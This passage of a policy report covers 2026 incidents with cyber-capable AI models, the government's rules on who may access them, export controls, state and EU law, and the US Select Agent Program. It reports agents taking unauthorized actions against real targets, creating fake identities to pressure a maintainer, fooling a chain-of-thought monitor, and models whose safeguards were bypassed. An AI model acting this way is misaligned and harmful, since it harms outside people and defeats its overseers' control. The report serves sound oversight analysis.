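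In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Even the lower rate is high for models that customers may direct at real systems with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic cautions that behavior in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

### Similar cases at AISI and Meta

Outside testers can cause the same kind of accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

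In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

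Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An independent testing company had misconfigured the model's internet access, as in Anthropic's case.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on July 23, cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, but as drafted it would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if these happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

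### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

Testing also gives contractors access to restricted models. In April, a private online group got into Mythos Preview using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Fortune (2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

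The evidence for the access is fairly good, since the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The claim that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks is weaker, because it came from an unnamed source. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor, and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor. If the report is accurate, outsiders used the model for two weeks, even though Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public and was vetting its customers.

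### Controls on models in development

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by July 25 and locked away its weights (the model's parameters). On August 7, when it announced that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI set out stricter controls for its more capable models in development, including isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

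For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone, though the incident had made them more urgent.

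OpenAI now requires high-risk code from models to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions, so that one failure should not let an agent out. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule directly addresses what went wrong in June, because the default is now to stop. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so the company will have a reason to cut back on it.

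The evidence that these controls work comes mostly from OpenAI's own tests. The company found that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to help its monitors recognize such behavior, so they may do worse on unfamiliar behavior.

In another test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. If these safeguards don't also lower a model's score, developers could leave them on during capability tests with little downside.

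OpenAI also built simulated tests from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging for Astra, but it doesn't show whether the new isolation would hold if a model did try to escape. METR and Redwood didn't review that either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned fixes.

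Anthropic's results suggest caution about monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in its incidents, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main ones. But another monitor, which reviews chains of thought afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

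Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until testers adopted new practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should now block internet access by default and check the block before every test. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model which targets are allowed, and monitor the run live. Internally, Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

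These practices address the known causes of Anthropic's incidents, since a simple check of the internet connection would probably have prevented all four. They did not yet cover customers at the end of August, when Anthropic was still working on similar guidance for partners using Mythos 5, who also run it without the cyber safeguards.

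## Government control over who gets access

In the cases so far, developers mostly decided who could use their permissive variants. In June 2026, the US government began taking part in those decisions. President Trump set up a voluntary program for testing powerful models and choosing their early users. Ten days later, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, and Anthropic withdrew the models for all users.

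### The executive order of June 2

Trump signed the order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier version and the final one cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials.

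The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

These 30 days come before the first limited release, and nothing in the order lets the government delay a public release. The order also states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not have created such a system without authority from an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress.

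One part of the program, the assessment of models, is not voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can assess any model it chooses and need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark, and can opt out only of handing over access. Although the designation carries no legal duties under the order, a secret finding that a model is dangerous could still influence officials who have other powers, such as those who control exports.

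The order is better suited to identifying powerful models than to telling variants apart. Fable and Mythos would probably receive the same designation under a test of hacking ability, although only Fable blocks most advanced security work. The program also leaves out biology, so it does not cover the main risk from a variant like GPT-Rosalind.

Section 2 focuses more on helping defenders. It directs agencies to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and prioritize repairs. The clearinghouse could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing if it has enough people to check the findings.

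### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday, June 9. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, even those inside the US, effective immediately. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

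Access to the models returned in stages. On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad.

In Anthropic's tests of the bypass, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could match the most serious result in Amazon's report, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could match all the results. If that is right, the controls did little to keep this kind of help from foreign users, who could get it from a Chinese company instead.

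Most of the public description of Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in presenting them as minor. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is useful evidence, but it too comes from Anthropic, and it concerns how hard the safeguards are to bypass in general, not how much harm this bypass could have done.

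The government's reasons are less clear. The Commerce Department sent its directive as a confidential letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The department did not explain in the letter what military intelligence work the models would make possible.

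The bypass alone also doesn't easily explain why the government restricted Mythos too. Mythos partners already had access without Fable's cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have been more broadly concerned about foreigners using a model this capable, or may have thought it simpler to restrict both versions at once.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, called the decision arbitrary because it did not follow from formal tests or an agreed threshold. The article also objected that acting after release disrupted customers everywhere, and that outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The criticism of the process is fair. A government that learns of a serious bypass after release needs a way to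 act quickly, but the administration could have first asked Anthropic to fix the classifier, a fix that took less than three weeks.

Nationality was also a poor basis for restricting a public model. Anthropic can check each member of a vetted program, but it does not have the same information about everyone with a Claude account. An order based on nationality is therefore easier to follow for the permissive variant than for the general version, even though the latter has more safeguards. This probably helps explain why some Mythos customers regained access before anyone could use Fable again.

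### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's legal authority was uncertain. Its letter used an "is informed" requirement, a notice to one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The letter covered sending the models out of the country and "release of the model" to a foreign national. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

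The difficulty, the Harvard Law Review essay argues, is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, but do not see the parameters, design or source code. In 2016, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing, which lets customers use a distant machine, as a service outside these rules.

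The department could reply that answers do reveal something, because a developer can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities this way. But the essay points to a similar problem with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program towards its source code, yet the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying does not count as a release for ordinary software, it is hard to see why it should for a chatbot.

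The essay finds problems with each of the other routes it considers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make controlled items. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone released the model, but the letter was about the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. The department could have put models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the category. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it protects the exchange of informational materials, which might include a model's answers.

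On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court, arguing that access to a model is not a release. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never settle the question. If using a model counts as an export, the government can require a license for any foreign customer of Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program. Otherwise, it has much less power over developers that decline its requests.

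### A scale for judging bypasses

Anthropic drew the lesson that the industry needed a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Without one, developers do not know which reports to handle first, and governments have no agreed point at which to intervene. On June 30, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

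| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

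The first two criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the others concern how soon the bypass could cause real harm. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain, since weaker models gave the same results. It would probably score low on breadth too, because Anthropic found it unlocked only one kind of routine defensive work.

Separating the criteria is useful because a bypass can be easy to use and still give an attacker almost nothing. But the outline gives no rule for combining the four scores, so two companies could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a bypass is an emergency. Anthropic promised an immediate response only to the most severe cases, such as a bypass that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would want to know about a serious bypass well before anyone used it to do such damage.

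Anthropic measures capability gain against a moving baseline, the tools available at the time, so the same bypass scores lower each time a rival releases a stronger model. OpenAI avoids this in biology by measuring uplift against the tools of 2021. A moving baseline is sensible for deciding which bypass to fix first, because a developer gains little by blocking help that people can get elsewhere. It is less suitable for judging total risk, since several developers could each release a dangerous model and score its bypasses as low.

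The scale does not directly apply to permissive variants, because a customer who lies about having permission to test a server, or a thief who takes over a vetted account, does not need to bypass anything. Anthropic described the scale as a work in progress and expected to share more details soon. It is unclear whether the companies have since agreed on a final version, or whether the government would use it.

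Along with the draft, Anthropic opened a program for researchers to report bypasses of Fable and promised to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures do not depend on agreement about the scale, and they may do more than it would to prevent another sudden suspension. If researchers report a bypass to Anthropic first, the company has a chance to fix it before officials decide what to do.

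### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman publicly announced the change as "bad news". According to a report by The Information, cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

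In OpenAI's public statement, the company chooses its partners and tells the government who they are, whereas in Altman's reported remarks, the government chooses them. The second arrangement is much closer to licensing, but the evidence for it is a news report of what Altman told staff.

The preview lasted less than two weeks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. That approval went beyond the June order, which describes early government access and joint selection of partners but not government approval of a public launch. The agencies also had not finished the voluntary framework, so no published rules governed the requests OpenAI was following.

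The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the export controls turned a voluntary program into a licensing system. OpenAI had just seen the government remove a competitor's model from the market, so it had good reason to agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of the preview, calling the program an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval.

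The description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well. OpenAI wanted to release the model, delayed it at the government's request, and released it once officials agreed. The description fits the program as a whole less well, because one delayed launch does not establish that every developer now needs permission. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution about a model with strong hacking skills. But even without an explicit threat, a company can see the risk of refusing, especially when the government has just shown what it can do.

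The Center for American Progress is also worried about favoritism. Without public rules, a president could give early access to one political party and not the other, or hold back a company while letting its competitor launch. The think tank does not claim that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to create that power by law and to require disclosure and court review. This seems better than the present arrangement for both developers and the public, because a company that disagreed with an order could see the reasons for it and challenge them.

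### The framework since August

The agencies met the order's August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final and that the administration would meet companies the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary assessments of a model's offensive hacking ability before wider release.

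Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported later in the month that the White House had told major developers the program would not include open-weight models. That is a large gap if the program is meant to address dangerous capability, but it makes more sense if the program is meant to choose early users, since an open-weight release has no list of approved customers.

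On August 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had taken a key role in the testing. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The White House's testing framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments matters in practice because the UK's AISI tests several American models. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms.

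The government has good reasons to keep the tests classified. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some tests may contain details of real weaknesses. Those reasons do not apply to the rules about who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review lasts or how a developer can object to a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish at least some of their criteria for applicants, but the government has not published any for the partners it helps to choose.

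The public may also be learning less from CAISI, which had tested models for years before the order. In May, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced expanded testing agreements with developers. It said developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI can therefore assess permissive variants directly. But in June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are accurate, outsiders lost one of the few sources of test results that did not come from a developer.

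In its June 30 commitments, Anthropic went further than the order by promising designated government partners early access to its safeguards as well as its models, so that they could test both before a broad release. This is useful because the safeguards are the part of Fable that most needs testing. Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards after a significant bypass.

On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a two-page safety agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that a company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from unintentionally hacking other systems.

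An outside auditor could provide information missing from the developers' announcements, such as tests of how well their vetting and monitoring work. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

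### What the law requires for a modified model

Several laws require developers to assess their models or publish information about them. Whether those duties apply again when a developer releases a more permissive variant depends mainly on how each law treats changes to an existing model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a version they have "substantially modified". Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A release to a few selected customers counts as deployment, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

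The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. A developer could reasonably decide that a variant trained only to refuse less is substantially modified, because the training changes its parameters and makes it more useful to an attacker. Another could decide it is not, because its capabilities are about the same. Switching off a classifier for approved customers is even less likely to qualify, since the model itself does not change.

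OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber without a system card. If it considered the variant substantially modified, SB 53 required it to publish the necessary information at launch. OpenAI may have decided that the variant did not qualify, or that its announcement and the existing card for Sol contained enough information. But once a large developer has published its definition of a substantial modification, it has to follow that definition, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

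SB 53 also fits biology better than cybersecurity. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is the concern about a permissive biology variant. The definition also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a person plans with a permissive variant and directs at each step may fall outside the definition, even if it does enormous damage.

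New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York revised it to follow California's law closely, so reducing a model's refusals should raise the same question of whether the developer has substantially modified the model. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028. A new variant would not trigger an audit, but an auditor might notice that a developer had treated a large change as minor if the audit covers decisions about individual variants and not only the developer's general procedures.

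The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. Under the European Commission's guidelines, further training by the same provider counts as part of the original model's life. GPT-5.6-Cyber would therefore count as part of GPT-5.6 under EU law, and OpenAI's duties for GPT-5.6 would extend to it if the company offered the variant in Europe.

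The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think a change has materially undermined this explanation. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish reassessing the risks before they offer the changed model.

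A developer that reduces a model's refusals would probably have to update its report under the Code. The Code treats both trained refusals and staged access as ways to reduce risk. A developer that removes most refusals and relies on vetting has replaced one with the other, so it needs a new explanation of why the risk is acceptable. The same applies to switching off classifiers, so the Code suits a pair like Fable and Mythos better than SB 53 does. However, the full report goes to the AI Office, so the public may see little of it. A variant offered only in the US, as GPT-Rosalind was at first, would not need a report.

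| Rule | What prompts a new report or assessment | Would fewer refusals alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | The developer volunteers, or the NSA chooses to test | No |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Depends on the developer's definition |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Depends on the developer's definition |
| Illinois SB 315 | The annual audit, from 2028 | Not for the audit |
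| EU Code of Practice | A change that undermines the case for accepting the risk | Probably, if the variant is on the EU market |

The state laws may also change. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode the reporting duties without replacing them, a developer releasing a permissive variant only in the US would have no comparable duty to tell the public what it had tested.

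## The US Select Agent Program and its record

The United States has had binding rules on access to dangerous pathogens since 1997. A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus needs federal approval, and so does each person who will handle them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates these pathogens, known as select agents.

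The program, like OpenAI and Anthropic with their permissive variants, has to decide who has a good reason to use something dangerous and then check what they do with it. It has done this for more than 20 years, so there is much more evidence about how well its controls work than about how well theirs work.

### How the rules grew

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that the supplier, the American Type Culture Collection, told Harris he needed an established laboratory to open an account. Harris, who had some training in microbiology, faxed false information on a fake letterhead. The supplier accepted it and shipped the vials to his home.

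The supplier's staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about the delivery time and described the experiments he was planning. They alerted the CDC, and police found the unopened vials in his car's glove compartment. No law prohibited him from having plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

In 1996, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to draw up a list of dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Morse, a CDC scientist, had co-chaired the committee that designed the approach. The rules, which took effect in April 1997, required anyone who shipped or received a listed agent to register with CDC, but exempted a laboratory that only kept anthrax bacteria it already had.

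In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories had the strain used in the letters, but CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had sent or received the bacteria since 1997.

Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason. It also barred certain groups of people from having select agents. The second law, from June 2002, extended registration to everyone who possesses or uses select agents, added agents that threaten crops and livestock, and allowed the government to inspect laboratories.

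At first, the same security rules applied to every agent on the list, which made legitimate research on the less dangerous ones difficult. In 2009, a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. President Obama ordered that the list be divided the following year, and a federal panel chose 13 agents for the new top category, Tier 1. Stricter rules for Tier 1 followed in 2012.

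### How the program works

The latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program, published in September 2025, gives these figures for 2024:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organizations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People with approved access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| People barred after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved transfers | 231 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
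| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

The rules apply only to agents on the program's list. The list includes agents that endanger people, such as the smallpox and Ebola viruses and the poison ricin, and agents that endanger animals or crops, such as the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease. When deciding whether to list an agent that endangers people, officials consider how much harm it does, how it spreads, and whether there are vaccines or treatments. They must review the list at least every two years. In 2005, they added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus.

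An organization that wants to use a select agent must register. Its application names the agents, the rooms and the people, and describes the planned work. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and the organization must renew its registration at least every three years. Between renewals, it must request approval to add an agent or change its research aims. The program approved 960 changes of various kinds in 2024. By contrast, OpenAI's approvals for Daybreak Red and GPT-Rosalind carry over to new models that the customer never applied for.

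This can be slow. The program approved seven new organizations in 2024, and one of them had applied in 2019.

Each person who will have access to select agents needs a legitimate reason and must pass a security risk assessment. New applicants send fingerprints to the FBI, which searches electronic records for anything that makes them a "restricted person" under the PATRIOT Act. Restricted persons include people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and people in the country illegally. The government can also refuse someone it reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism. Approval lasts three years.

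The FBI's check excludes very few people. It identified 18 in 2024, of whom seven were in the country illegally and six had a serious conviction. Four appealed, and all lost. The check may also deter people who expect to fail from applying, but someone with a clean record and harmful plans would pass it.

Every organization also appoints a responsible official, who makes sure that it follows the rules and has to pass the same check.

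About half of the registered organizations have Tier 1 agents. These organizations must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and continue to assess it afterwards. They must also brief staff every year on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior by colleagues. The physical requirements include three barriers around the agents and an alarm system. These rules are meant to guard against an approved person becoming dangerous, a change that a records check every three years could easily miss.

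Organizations keep inventories of their agents and need permission before each transfer. The recipient must be registered for the agent, so the supplier could not legally send plague bacteria to someone like Harris today.

Inspectors examine laboratories, read records and interview staff, sometimes on unannounced visits. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them on time, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding.

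Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must report it immediately. Releases include needlesticks and spills outside a safety cabinet, as well as escapes from the building. None of the 273 releases reported in 2024 made anyone ill. Of the nine organizations that reported losses, one found the missing material and the other eight had made mistakes in their records.

Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories, reported 190 of the 273 releases. These laboratories do not have to register to test a patient's sample, and their staff may handle the sample without special protection before they know what it contains. They also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, so the laboratories that the program vets most thoroughly had only a small share of the exposures.

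When inspectors find a violation, the response depends on how serious it is. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* ranges from low-risk findings to those that can lead to an immediate stop to some or all work. The program can also agree on a plan of corrections, suspend or revoke a registration, or refer the organization to investigators who can seek fines. It refers possible crimes to the FBI. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) reports that the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 through 2016, when about 300 organizations were registered.

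People who seem to have meant no harm can still face criminal penalties. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could have kept him out of a military career.

### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

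The most serious known attack with a select agent probably came from someone with approved access. In 2010, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The FBI's case relied partly on genetic analysis that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. Investigators also cited his psychological problems and his unexplained late nights in the laboratory before the mailings. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to the flask but could not by itself establish the source of the spores. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal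 programs for Congress, later criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues also doubted that he could have made the spores unnoticed. The FBI replied that its conclusion was based on the whole investigation, not just the science.

The dispute continues. A 2026 review, *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, still calls the attack a suspected insider crime. But the case for guarding against insiders holds even if Ivins was innocent. If the spores came from a federal laboratory, as Morse considers likely, someone with access to it was probably involved.

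The rules in force in 2001 could not have stopped such a person, because they covered only transfers. The FBI's current check might not have either. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. But the FBI's check excludes people on mental health grounds only if a court or similar authority has ruled on their condition or they have been committed to an institution.

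The Tier 1 suitability rules address this problem better, but they rely on employers asking the right questions and on colleagues reporting what they see. The program publishes how many people the FBI's check excludes, but apparently not how many fail a suitability assessment, so it is hard to tell how strictly organizations apply the rules.

One advantage an AI developer has in dealing with insiders is that it can record every request an approved user makes, whereas a flask holds no record of who took a sample from it or why. The developer loses this advantage with customers who have zero data retention.

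### Accidents in approved laboratories

Registration and background checks did not prevent a series of serious mistakes in federal laboratories. In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to other CDC laboratories after using a method that had not reliably killed the bacteria. Staff at the receiving laboratories handled the samples without the protection they would have used for live anthrax. CDC first estimated that about 75 people might have been exposed, though none became ill.

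The next month, the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in the storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus. An international agreement allows only two laboratories in the world to keep the virus. No inventory listed the vials, so an inspector checking the freezers against the inventory would have had no reason to look for them.

In May 2015, the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax bacteria by mistake. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the shipments went to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Neither these shipments nor the smallpox vials infected anyone.

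In both anthrax cases, the senders were approved to work with live bacteria but believed they were sending dead ones. Since properly killed bacteria are not select agents, the senders did not ask for approval, and the recipients did not take the usual precautions. The controls worked only if someone had classified the material correctly. Anthropic had a similar problem with its security tests in 2026, when it ran models without the usual monitoring because it believed the models had no internet connection.

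The program also did not know how often laboratories had failed to kill their samples. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, an earlier report in the same series, found 11 such incidents from 2003 through 2015 in addition to the 10 the program knew of. It concluded that the true total was unknown, partly because the program did not ask laboratories to identify this kind of incident on its reporting form. Most of the program's other figures also depend on what laboratories report, which is a good reason to be careful with them.

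After the Dugway discovery, an Army investigation made 35 recommendations. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Department of Defense had made progress on them but still needed to manage its safety program better.

### Independence and risk-based inspection

The 2014 accident at CDC also raised the question of who should inspect the regulator's own laboratories. CDC and the Department of Agriculture each run half of the program, and both own laboratories that it regulates. In its 2017 report, GAO listed five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement authority. GAO found that the program did not fully meet all five and had never assessed the risks of its own structure.

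GAO made 11 recommendations and has since marked all of them as implemented. CDC now leads inspections of APHIS's laboratories, and APHIS leads inspections of CDC's. An outside review in 2019 suggested eight further ways to make the program more independent. A senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the remaining risks.

These changes are useful, but two agencies that inspect each other are less independent than a separate inspector would be, because each has a reason to be lenient. In Great Britain, for example, a separate health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens. The conflict of interest is stronger when an AI developer decides whether its own variant is safe enough to release, because the developer earns money from the release.

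GAO's other main concern was that inspectors might not be spending enough of their time on the most dangerous laboratory activities. It recommended that the program identify those activities and direct inspections to them. The program responded by giving each organization two scores, one based on features such as its size and the agents it has, and the other on its past violations.

Using these scores is better than treating every laboratory alike, but they rank organizations, while GAO had asked about activities. A small laboratory with a clean record could start an unusually dangerous project and still have low scores. It is also unclear how much the scores affected inspections. GAO accepted in September 2020 that the program was using them, but an official at a regulated laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that the COVID-19 pandemic had "thrown that out the window".

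In 2008, GAO examined perimeter security at the country's maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and found that CDC had approved two of them despite weak security. The three with strong security had it because the agencies that owned or controlled them imposed requirements beyond the select agent rules. The Tier 1 rules later added specific requirements for barriers and alarms.

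### Laboratories outside the system

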